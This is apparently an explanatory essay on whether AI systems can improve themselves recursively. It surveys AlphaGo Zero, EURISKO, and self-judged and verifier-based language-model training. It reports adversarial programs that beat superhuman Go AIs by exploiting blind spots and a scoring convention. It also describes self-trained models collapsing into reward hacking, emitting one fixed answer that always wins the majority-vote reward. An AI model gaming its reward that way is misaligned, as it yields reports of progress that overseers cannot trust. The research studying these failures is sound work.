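Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* offers AlphaGo Zero as a reason not to dismiss Good's intelligence explosion. The speed of the program's improvement supports the comparison, but the improvement was not recursive in Good's sense because the program could change only its weights. People supplied the rules, the goal of winning, the learning algorithm, the network design and the hardware.

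The loop had some feedback, because a better network guided a better search, which produced better examples for the next network. But getting stronger at Go did not make the program any better at designing Go programs.

People designed the network. Silver and colleagues compared several designs on a fixed set of games and found that a newer type of network raised the program's rating by more than 600 points. Merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. Each AlphaGo version played better than the last, and DeepMind's researchers learned something from it about building the next. The series therefore comes closer to Good's argument than any single program does, although the researchers designed every successor themselves.

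AlphaGo Zero's progress also slowed. According to Discover, the program passed AlphaGo Master after 21 days of the 40-day run, having started from random play and surpassed the best professionals. It gained only about 330 more rating points in the last 19 days, based on its final lead over Master. These figures are approximate because the team rated programs at different playing speeds during and after training. Progress may have slowed because the network's size was fixed, because the training steps were reduced in size as planned, or because the program was nearing perfect play, but these causes can't be separated using this run alone.

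### Gaps in superhuman play

A program that beats every human can still play badly in some positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by a refined version of AlphaZero's method. The attacking programs played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They had no access to KataGo's weights, but they could run its network to predict its replies when searching ahead.

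The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but won more than 97% of games against it at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then capturing the ring before KataGo recognises the danger. Human experts have learned this method and can use it without a computer, and it works against several other superhuman Go programs.

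Idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy no opponent can exploit, but a real program learns mainly about the positions that come up in its own games. If its network misjudges rings of stones and neither copy of the program ever attacks one, no game result will correct the error.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had already tried the first, starting a small share of self-play games from positions containing rings. The resulting networks resisted the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 56% of games against a May 2024 network, the newest in the study, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

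For the second defence, the researchers trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games at a moderate search setting, though only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type behind most language models. That program lost 78% of its games to an adapted attacker, which suggests that the original network design was not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, but they did not test other training methods.

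The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks, and defending against any one known attack took little compute. Training against a much wider range of opponents might eventually close the gaps. The ring weakness still matters for self-improvement in general because even an accurate outside check can correct only the mistakes that a system makes while being checked. The rules scored KataGo's games correctly, but the weakness survived because those games did not include the ones that would have exposed it.

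### EURISKO, a program that changed its own rules

Decades before AlphaGo Zero, a program called Eurisko did alter part of its own method. Its predecessor was AM, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s to explore mathematics by following heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM's early discoveries caused excitement, and Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that it seemed to bring "super-intelligent machines to our doorstep". But its progress petered out, which Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed to AM's inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it opened up.

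Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as one more subject to explore. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so its heuristics could examine and modify one another.

EURISKO had its greatest success in a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets of ships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand. The program then varied its fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winning and losing fleets into new design rules. Most human players built about 20 large ships, but EURISKO settled on 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and won the national tournament in 1981.

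The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of EURISKO's best designs illegal. But EURISKO had also formed a general heuristic, that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it. This helped it find a new fleet quickly, and it won again. One discovery did make the next easier, which is a modest instance of what Good had in mind.

Lenat himself played a large part in this. About every 12 hours of running time, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%. Whenever EURISKO modified its control code, which determined what it worked on next, it introduced bugs. In mathematics, about 500 hours of running produced 11 valuable heuristics, but "no powerful new heuristics" specific to the fields it was studying.

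Each new subject also required people to enter many concepts and starting rules by hand. According to the encyclopedia of LessWrong, an online forum, this led Lenat to start Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge. Most of what is known about EURISKO comes from Lenat himself. Its source code became available only after his death in 2023, when, according to LessWrong, it turned up in a Stanford archive.

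EURISKO did best where a simulated battle could show which of two designs was better. In mathematics, it used its own rules to judge which ideas were interesting, and Lenat checked the ideas afterwards. This fits the view that a self-modifying program needs an outside check. Lenat suggested a different reason for the weaker results in mathematics: people had already explored these fields so thoroughly that simple methods had little left to find.

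### What Go has that general tasks lack

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on other "structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials. Go's structure helps a self-taught program in at least five ways.

The goal in Go never changes, but in most work people revise their goals as they learn. For example, a customer who sees the first version of a program often asks for a different one. Zenil and colleagues point out that a standard of improvement must stay meaningful as the system changes, which is guaranteed in Go but uncertain almost everywhere else.

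A computer can also score a finished game correctly with little computation, though the scoring rules needed some care. Human players agree on which stones are dead before they count the score, whereas AlphaGo Zero and KataGo trained under a convention that a machine can apply to any final position. One of the attacking programs that Wang and colleagues trained exploited this difference. It got KataGo, playing without search, to end the game while scattered enemy stones remained in territory that KataGo seemed to control. Under the convention, KataGo got no points for that territory. An automatic judge of essays or business plans can be exploited in many more ways like this.

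Because the rules of Go specify exactly which position follows each move, AlphaGo Zero could examine 1,600 lines of play before choosing a move. Nobody can calculate a competitor's response to a price cut that exactly. Approximate simulators exist for many real situations, but a program that learns from a simulator also learns its errors. In EURISKO's war game, for example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101, so that the first hit removed only one person. Lenat accepted that few of its discoveries would help a real navy.

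Trials in Go are also fast. AlphaGo Zero's first run completed about 19 games a second. Running 4.9 million trials one after another, at one a day, would take more than 13,000 years. Laboratories can run experiments in parallel, and a good experiment gives more information than a single win or loss, but a drug trial still takes years.

Progress is also harder to measure in a general system. In Go, one win rate was enough to decide whether a new network should replace the old one. A new general system might write better code than its predecessor but give worse medical advice, and somebody would have to decide how much each matters. Even in Go, a single number can be misleading. Elo ratings assume that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat a weak one, but the attacker loses to amateurs even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

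Most intellectual work has some of these advantages and lacks others:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Laboratory science | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fixed once someone states the theorem | Set by a specification that people often revise | Depends on the question chosen | Disputed and changeable |
| Scoring | Correct if a proof checker does it | Cheap, but tests miss faults | Expensive and noisy | Late, and hard to separate from luck |
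| Simulator | Exact for each step of a proof | Exact for the code, poor for its users | Approximate | Poor |
| Time per trial | Seconds to hours | Seconds to hours | Hours to years | Months to decades |
| Measure of progress | Theorems proved, but not their importance | Tests passed and speed, but not ease of maintenance | Several, often in conflict | None agreed |

Mathematics with a proof checker is the most like Go, and strategy, such as running a company or choosing a research programme, is the least like it. A task may have only some of Go's advantages. Experiments are slow and noisy, but persuasive writing cannot change their results. Software tests run in seconds, but a badly wrong program may still pass them. Building better language models involves programming, experiments and strategy, so some parts of the job are much more like Go than others.

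### An evaluator that has to improve

The rules of Go determine the winner as reliably for superhuman players as for beginners. Tests of a general system often become less useful as the system improves. For example, a set of easy programming problems can distinguish between weak models, but every strong model gets full marks. Similarly, a reader who can spot a bad student essay may be unable to tell a good research plan from a slightly better one.

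To keep improving, such a system needs a better evaluator, and something has to show that the new evaluator is better. The system's own judgement cannot show this, and using another evaluator raises the same question about that one. According to Scientific American, people still decide which changes to AI systems count as genuine progress, but this avoids the problem only as long as people can tell which changes are improvements.

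AlphaGo Zero solved a small version of this problem. Its search compares unfinished positions using a learned evaluator, the forecast v. The forecast was worthless at first, but training could correct it using the result of every finished game. The evaluator improved along with the player because the rules of Go determined how each finished game was scored, independently of both.

A general system could do the same wherever its judgements can eventually be checked against results, but it may get few results. Suppose a model ranks research proposals and a laboratory carries them out to test the ranking. The laboratory might get a hundred results in several years, whereas AlphaGo Zero got millions in three days. It would also have to carry out some of the proposals that the model ranked low. If it funded only those ranked high, it would never discover which good proposals the model had ranked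 too low, just as KataGo's self-play did not reveal that it misjudged rings.

Human scientists have the same difficulty, yet they have improved their instruments and methods for centuries without a perfect judge. Zenil and colleagues attribute the reliability of science to the many ways a conjecture can fail, including measurements, failed replications, contradictions and engineering tests. A machine would need some equivalent. They also argue that when models can produce proposals very easily, the bottleneck becomes finding out which are right. The need for a better evaluator therefore does not rule out general self-improvement, but it could make its pace depend on the supply of outside results.

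### Whether skill transfers from checkable tasks

A general system may not need a check for every task. It could practise on mathematics, code, games and forecasts, where results can be checked, and so become better at planning, noticing its own errors and abandoning a bad approach. If those habits carry over, the system would also get better at research strategy without being scored on it. Scientific American suggests that flexible reasoning, learned in one field and applied in another, may be what current systems lack for an intelligence explosion.

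The game programs are weak evidence about whether learning transfers between tasks. AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, so it could not show transfer between games. The attempts to defend KataGo are discouraging, because training against some rings of stones gave little protection against slightly different ones that a human player would handle the same way. But those networks were trained only on Go. A language model starts with knowledge of many subjects and uses the same weights for all of them, which makes transfer more likely.

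Researchers could test this directly by taking two copies of a model, training one further on checkable tasks only, and comparing the two on work that has no automatic score. Experts could grade the work without knowing which copy produced it, though a confident style might sway them. A stricter method would be to have both copies predict which of several untried experiments will succeed, and then run them all. The researchers would also need to rule out superficial gains, such as the better formatting that Song and colleagues found.

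A positive result would establish transfer for one round of training, but Good's argument requires more. The improved copy would have to train a stronger successor than the original copy could with the same computers, and that successor would have to do the same.

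## Experiments in which a model judges its own answers

Most questions that people put to a language model come without anything like the rules of Go. Even a mathematics problem has an answer key only if somebody has worked it out. Many researchers have therefore tried training a model with the model itself as the judge. Most versions follow the same steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question in a collection.
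2. The model picks winners, either by majority vote or by grading each answer.
3. Training makes the winning answers more likely. Some versions also make the losing answers less likely.
4. The updated model starts again at step 1.

A model that judges its own answers forms a closed loop, since nothing outside the model determines which answers are right. The generation-verification gap limits how much the model can improve in a single round. The experiments below also show what happens over repeated rounds.

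### Early self-training and self-correction

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), in which a model chose among its own worked solutions by vote and then trained on the winning ones. By 2024 researchers were also working on "self-rewarding" models, which grade their own responses to open-ended requests and learn to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model risks reinforcing its own biases as a judge. Most early methods that relied on agreement between answers stopped after one or a few rounds, so they gave little evidence about long-running loops.

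A simpler idea is to have a model reread and correct its answers without any training, but this is unreliable. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion weights, criticised and revised its answers to 100 logic puzzles. One round of revision fixed 27 of the 41 wrong answers but spoiled 12 of the 59 right ones. The 1-billion-weight version spoiled about as many answers as it fixed, especially on harder puzzles.

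### Majority voting as a reward

Newer methods use the vote to set rewards in reinforcement learning. In Zuo and colleagues' test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers a question 64 times, and software treats the most common final answer as correct. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't, and the model trains on 32 of the 64. The software repeats the vote as the model's weights change, so the answer treated as correct can change too.

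Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students. However, the model had trained on the test questions, without their answers, so its score is closer to that of a student who has practised on the exam paper. It still improved when Zuo and colleagues trained it on one test and scored it on others. Training on a test of graduate-level science questions slightly lowered its score on that test.

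TTRL also exceeded the limit that voting sets when questions are independent. On one set of competition problems, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority votes. Practice on some questions had evidently helped with others. But part of the gain may have come from learning to finish answers within the token limit. In another test, the same model solved 26% of the easiest problems and 22% of the hardest before training, which suggests that difficulty was not the main obstacle. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model solved 71% of those problems.

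Training can work even when many votes are wrong. Early in the AIME run, the vote was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. For example, 11 of 64 answers might agree on a wrong number, while 3 are right and the other 50 are scattered over different wrong numbers. The vote then picks the wrong number, but those 50 answers still get zero reward, as they should, so 78% of the rewards are correct.

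This figure can make the method look better than it is, because every answer that training reinforces in the example is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that a majority-vote reward entrenches the model's most likely answer even when it is wrong. When agreement is weak, the votes are better evidence of which answers are wrong than of which one is right. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore rewards the winning answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses the votes to rule answers out.

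Sampling more answers reduces the effect of chance on a majority vote, but not the bias of a model whose most common answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a system generally cannot identify this bias without outside supervision, so their method addresses only the effect of chance.

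### When models learn to agree

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar method for longer and tested it on problems outside the training set. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems and compared each run with one that used the true answers. Early on, both kinds of training worked about equally well. At its peak, self-judged training had roughly doubled the model's accuracy.

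On the largest collection, of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving accuracy slowly. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns a perfect reward, because a model that answers "1" to everything always matches the majority of its own answers. The model's reward for agreement jumped just as its accuracy fell.

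Shafayat and colleagues could keep the model's peak performance by stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. Those answers are an outside check, although the method needs far fewer of them than ordinary supervised training.

Other models failed in similar ways. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared two rewards, agreement with the majority answer and the model's own confidence. Under prolonged training, only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable, and only when the reward was agreement with the majority. When the reward was confidence, it collapsed after about 200 steps.

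Training statistics can also fail to show signs of collapse. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, trained three copies of Qwen3-8B with majority-vote rewards on the same hard problems in the same order. All three began repeating themselves endlessly, one after one round of training, one after two and one after three. Between the first and second rounds, one copy's votes became more unanimous and rose from 78% to 85% correct, while the share of its test answers that reached the length limit rose from 47% to 96%. The method did not cause a collapse on an easier set of problems with a shorter length limit, so the reward alone may not explain the collapse.

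### R-Zero and self-written questions

TTRL still needs a supply of questions. In R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, developed at Tencent and several universities, the model writes those too. Two copies of the same model take different roles. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one 10 times. If p is the share of answers that match the majority, the Challenger's reward is

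1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble one another. A question that splits the Solver 5 to 5 earns the full reward of 1, while one on which 9 of 10 answers agree earns only 0.2. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, software keeps those on which between 3 and 7 answers match the majority, and the Solver trains on the majority answers.

Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B's average score on mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1. Its score on general reasoning tests rose from 26.3 to 31.2, although it was trained only on mathematics, which is some evidence that skill transfers. Training on a human-labelled dataset instead gave a mathematics score of 49.0, and using R-Zero first and then the human-labelled data gave 51.3.

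In the fourth round the mathematics score fell to 46.5. A model with 0.6 billion weights had already peaked after one round, and one with 1.7 billion after two. To look for the cause, Huang, Yu and colleagues checked the majority answers to samples of the questions against answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI. They matched 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

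R-Zero's design contributes to this decline by rewarding the Challenger for questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, which is where voting is least reliable. A badly worded question can produce as much disagreement as a hard one.

Lack of variety is another likely cause. In the *R-Diverse* (2026) experiments, R-Zero's mathematics score on the same model fell to 42.9 by the fifth round, which would cancel nearly all its gains. A modified version with more varied questions kept improving through all five rounds and reached 52.6. Chen and colleagues describe a broader study of self-play in language models, which found that self-play normally collapses when either the filtering of training data or the link between reward and reality fails.

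### Self-judgement compared with true answers

In their main experiments, Qi and colleagues measured how much a model loses by judging itself on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, Ann might say "Bob is a knave" and Bob might say "We are both knights." If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false and Bob would be a knight. But then Bob's statement would also be false, which is impossible for a knight. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. The researchers always knew the answer and could control the difficulty by changing the number of people, since two people allow 4 combinations of identities and eight allow 256.

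Gemma wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. Software kept the answers with clear enough verdicts, paired accepted answers with rejected ones, and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. The comparison runs used the true solutions instead of the model's verdicts. Most training used puzzles with two or three people, while the tests included puzzles with up to eight.

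| Training of Gemma 3 4B | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One self-judged round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| One round with self-criticism and revision | 75.8% | 46.4% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
| Three self-judged rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Two self-judged rounds, easy puzzles first | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
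| One round with true answers | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| Two rounds with true answers, easy puzzles first | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

Self-judgement improved the model's performance, including on puzzles harder than any in training, but one round with true answers beat every self-judged version. A self-judged round followed by one with true answers reached 53.3%, as good as two rounds with true answers. In the reverse order, the self-judged round added little, and the model reached only 48.0%.

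The model became a better judge after training on answers it had judged itself. In a test on 100 answers, its verdicts were right 55% of the time before training and 72% after one round. Runaway improvement would require later rounds to produce larger gains, but accuracy on the puzzles rose by 9.7 points in the first round, 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. Reusing the same puzzles in every round may have contributed to this slowdown. The share of puzzles that the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%, which is consistent with sharpening.

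Results depended strongly on model size. The 1B model improved from 7.8% to 8.4% at best using its own verdicts, and several settings made it worse, whereas using the true answers instead raised it to 12.5%. It could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given 50 of each, it accepted 16 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The 4B model accepted 26 right answers and 21 wrong ones, a small difference but enough to learn from when the software kept only the clearer verdicts.

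The 12B model reached 52.8% with criticism and revision, almost matching the 53.6% it reached with true answers. Qi and colleagues attribute this to its greater ability to judge and revise. But it had started at 47.5%, so even true answers added only six points, which left little room for a gap between the two methods. Both methods helped only slightly on the hardest puzzles, those with six to eight people, where the model went from 24.4% to 27.5% with revision and to 27.0% with true answers.

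The gains were smaller elsewhere. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the puzzles rose from 17.3% to 19.4%, compared with 30.6% when training used the true answers. When Gemma 4B trained on a large collection of mathematics and science questions, many without a checkable answer, its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 75.8% to 77.4%. Doubling the training data to 40,000 pairs of answers gave little further benefit and lowered some scores.

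### How an untrained model can appear to improve

Small gains like these are easy to mismeasure. Xu and colleagues showed this with a frozen control, a copy of Qwen3-8B that they left untrained but tested in the same way as the trained copies, so any change in its results had to come from the measurement.

Some studies count a problem as newly learned if the model never solved it before training and solved it at least once afterwards. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing all of 128 attempts. If it does, it still has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in the next 128, with no training in between. In one comparison, the frozen model appeared to learn 7 of the 25 competition problems it had previously failed, solving each of the seven exactly once.

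Requiring two successes removed all seven, but a single control run can also be misleading. When Xu and colleagues made 110 such comparisons between tests of the untrained model, 5.8% of the problems still counted as learned under the stricter rule.

Testing each problem once is no more reliable, even if the model always picks the most likely next token. On 200 mathematics problems, the frozen model appeared to learn six and forget nine between two runs, mainly because the server processed many requests together, which slightly altered the calculations. Sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. A limit on answer length caused a different error, because copies trained on another model's long-winded solutions reached the limit more often and the test recorded this as lost ability.

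To avoid these errors, Xu and colleagues pooled 11 tests of the untrained model, giving 1,408 attempts at each of 60 recent competition problems. They then checked whether each trained copy's success rate was higher than chance would explain. They found no improvements when they applied the same check to the untrained model.

One experiment compared three forms of self-training with distillation, in which the model learns from the solutions of a stronger model, in this case OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b. Of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times, distillation improved 8 to 11, depending on the run, and self-training improved 0 to 2. Distillation raised overall accuracy by 13 to 16 points, while fine-tuning on majority votes changed it by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three runs.

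STaR, one of the self-training methods, kept only answers that matched the true ones, and it also improved just 2 of the 22 problems. Distillation used the same filter, so on these problems a reliable check on the model's own solutions helped much less than solutions from a stronger model. Of the 10 problems that the untrained model had never solved, distillation improved 5 and majority voting 2 across all runs, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

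Self-training also damaged existing abilities. Xu and colleagues assembled 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, of which the untrained model solved 711 at least half the time. After training on majority votes, the model lost 88 of those 711, meaning its success rate on them fell below about 41%. After training with STaR it lost 106, although average accuracy on the full set rose from 55.0% to 60.6%. The frozen control typically lost 8. The problems were chosen to be borderline, so the losses would be smaller on an ordinary mix. Still, more than half of the losses were larger than any change in the frozen model's success rates.

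The training used one family of models and lasted only three rounds, with about 270 updates to a small set of added weights. Longer training might reach more of the rare problems, or destroy more of what the model could already do.

### Why results disagree

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) calls the question of when training without labels works "unsettled". Studies differ in their models, training length, tests, and how much outside information enters the loop. The last difference is easy to miss when a method is advertised as using no data.

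J-Zero has produced one of the most positive results. It adds a Judge to R-Zero's Challenger and Solver so the loop can also handle open-ended tasks such as creative writing. The Judge trains on pairs of answers, and the system assumes which answer in each pair is better from how they were produced. It assumes that the Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering, and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written in a single pass. With Qwen3-4B, scores rose through all ten rounds, from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. In the same study, R-Zero peaked after two rounds.

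This addresses the problem that the evaluator has to improve along with the system. When Chu and colleagues kept the Judge fixed, progress stopped after about three rounds. However, the Judge began as an existing reward model that other researchers had trained on preferences curated by people and AI systems. The version with the fixed Judge still reached 52.7 and 16.4, so most of the gain did not depend on the Judge's learning within the loop. The assumed rankings were also unreliable at first. With Claude Opus 4.8 as an independent grader, the answer assembled from subtasks was rated better in only 21% of first-round comparisons, though this later rose to 70–80%.

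*SQL-Zero* (2026) reports another success, in translating ordinary questions into database queries. A 3-billion-parameter model that practised on its own questions scored 1.8 to 3.4 points higher than a copy trained on 8,390 human-written examples for the same 64 databases. Running a query can serve as an outside check, so this result is weaker evidence for self-judgement in subjects without such a check.

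### From small models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 12 billion weights or fewer, and the largest model Zuo and colleagues trained had 32 billion. The leading companies' models are far more capable and have already had extensive reinforcement learning. Such training doesn't rule out further gains, since TTRL raised one small model's score on AIME 2024 from 51.7% to 69.2% after the model had already learned to reason at length.

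The trends with size are encouraging for self-training but hard to extrapolate. Larger Gemma models judged better, and larger models in R-Zero declined later than smaller ones, but models of every size that Huang, Yu and colleagues followed for four rounds eventually declined. Even the 27-billion-weight Gemma's accuracy in judging Knights and Knaves puzzles varied from 68% to 90% with the wording of the instructions, and finding the best wording required the true answers.

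The choice of tasks also limits the evidence. Researchers favour puzzles and competition mathematics because the results can be marked and because two correct solutions end in the same short answer, which makes voting possible. Two good research plans may share nothing that a program could count as agreement, so a model would have to grade them instead.

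## Experiments with an outside check, and the limit of human knowledge

Training on true answers avoids the collapse that ended many self-judged runs, but it leaves a more basic objection unanswered. Many sceptics believe that a language model can never get past its human sources, however good the check. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model learns from text that people wrote.
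2. Training rewards the model for matching that text.
3. Nothing can surpass a source by learning to match it.
4. So a language model cannot exceed what humans know.

If a model can't exceed "what humans know", that limit could be what any individual knows, what all people collectively know, or everything people could eventually work out. A model exceeds the first limit if it outperforms everyone whose work it learned from, and the second if it proves a theorem that nobody had proved. No result could show that a model had exceeded the third, but a limit that distant would leave room for enormous progress.

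In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) similarly worry that people may have little to teach a model through feedback once it matches their abilities.

### Imitators that beat the people they imitate

Premise 3 fails even for a model that only imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models (50 million weights each) on written records of games from the chess website Lichess. The records contained only the moves and results, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500. They estimated each model's rating from 300 games against weakened versions of the chess program Stockfish.

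The models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model was therefore about 500 points above the best players it had learned from, and would score roughly 95% against them. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the best of those players.

The gain came from averaging. Suppose that in a given position 40% of players find the good move and 10% choose each of six bad moves. A model that imitates them perfectly, picking moves with the same probabilities, plays the good move 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can never beat the best of its teachers, because its expected score is the average of theirs. But the software that runs the model can lower the temperature, τ, a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5 the good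 move's share rises from 40% to 73%, and near zero the model plays it every time. The chess models did best at τ = 0.001, which in effect takes a majority vote among the players.

Voting helps only when people make different mistakes. Players rated up to 1500 varied less in their moves than the weaker groups did, and Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model gained nothing. They also warn that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. The team left out games by the many Lichess players rated well above 1500.

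### From STaR to Absolute Zero

Premises 1 and 2 describe pretraining. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model trains on text that it wrote itself, which need not resemble anything a person wrote.

An early version was STaR, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question, and software keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model gets a question wrong, the software gives it the correct answer, and the model tries again to write reasoning that leads to that answer. The original model then trains on everything the software kept, and the cycle repeats. With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, STaR reached 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 60.0% when GPT-J trained on the answers alone. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, also trained on the answers alone,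 scored 73.0%. People had written the questions and answers but almost none of the reasoning.

*Absolute Zero*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), does without the human questions and answers as well. One model sets itself programming problems and solves them, and running the code supplies the verdict. Each problem has a short program, an input and an output. For example, a program might reverse a list and drop the first item, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 1]. Hiding one of the three parts gives three kinds of problem:

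- With the output hidden, the model must predict what the program will return.
- With the input hidden, it must find an input that produces the given output. Any input that works counts as correct.
- With the program hidden, it must write one from several examples, and software tests the result on examples it held back.

Before accepting a problem, the software runs the program to confirm that it works, avoids unsafe operations and gives the same output every time. The model earns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. For setting a problem, it earns 1 − s, where s is its average success rate over several attempts at that problem, or 0 if s is 0. A problem it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it always solves earns nothing. Absolute Zero can measure difficulty against a definite right answer, unlike R-Zero, which judges difficulty by disagreement.

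Starting from a single trivial program, the loop raised the average coding score of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 56.6 to 61.6. The model's average mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the loop contained no mathematics problems. Its combined average across both subjects was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on human-chosen examples. Larger models gained more, with the combined average rising by 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

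The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training. Pretraining had already exposed the model to a great deal of human code and mathematics. Some of the improvement in mathematics may also come from learning to lay out and finish its answers properly. The experiment still shows that a model can write its own useful exercises if something else marks them.

### The pass@k dispute

A model that learns from its own successes needs some successes to begin with. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show how this works out in a common training method. The model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt changes the weights in proportion to its advantage:

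advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, and each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attempts have no effect on training. The model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, even though it has the most to learn from them.

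In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained models could solve problems that their starting models could not. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

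Lucky guesses explain little of this. The team read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest school arithmetic problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that the starting model had solved. On a competition test, the starting model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the score however many attempts the model was given. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. This is the same effect as sharpening.

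This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so its pass@256 score is close to that of a model that solves the problem reliably. Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right half the time, it will finish a 20-step task in about one attempt in a million. If its accuracy rises to 95% per step, it will finish 36% of attempts. That improvement could be called sharpening, but for practical purposes it is a new ability.

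Some later results support Yue. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the starting model could solve all 29 of the arithmetic problems that training had apparently taught it to solve, given 64 attempts at each. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern for factual recall, where the gap between trained and untrained models narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, but the test had only 30 problems, so the drop represents a single problem.

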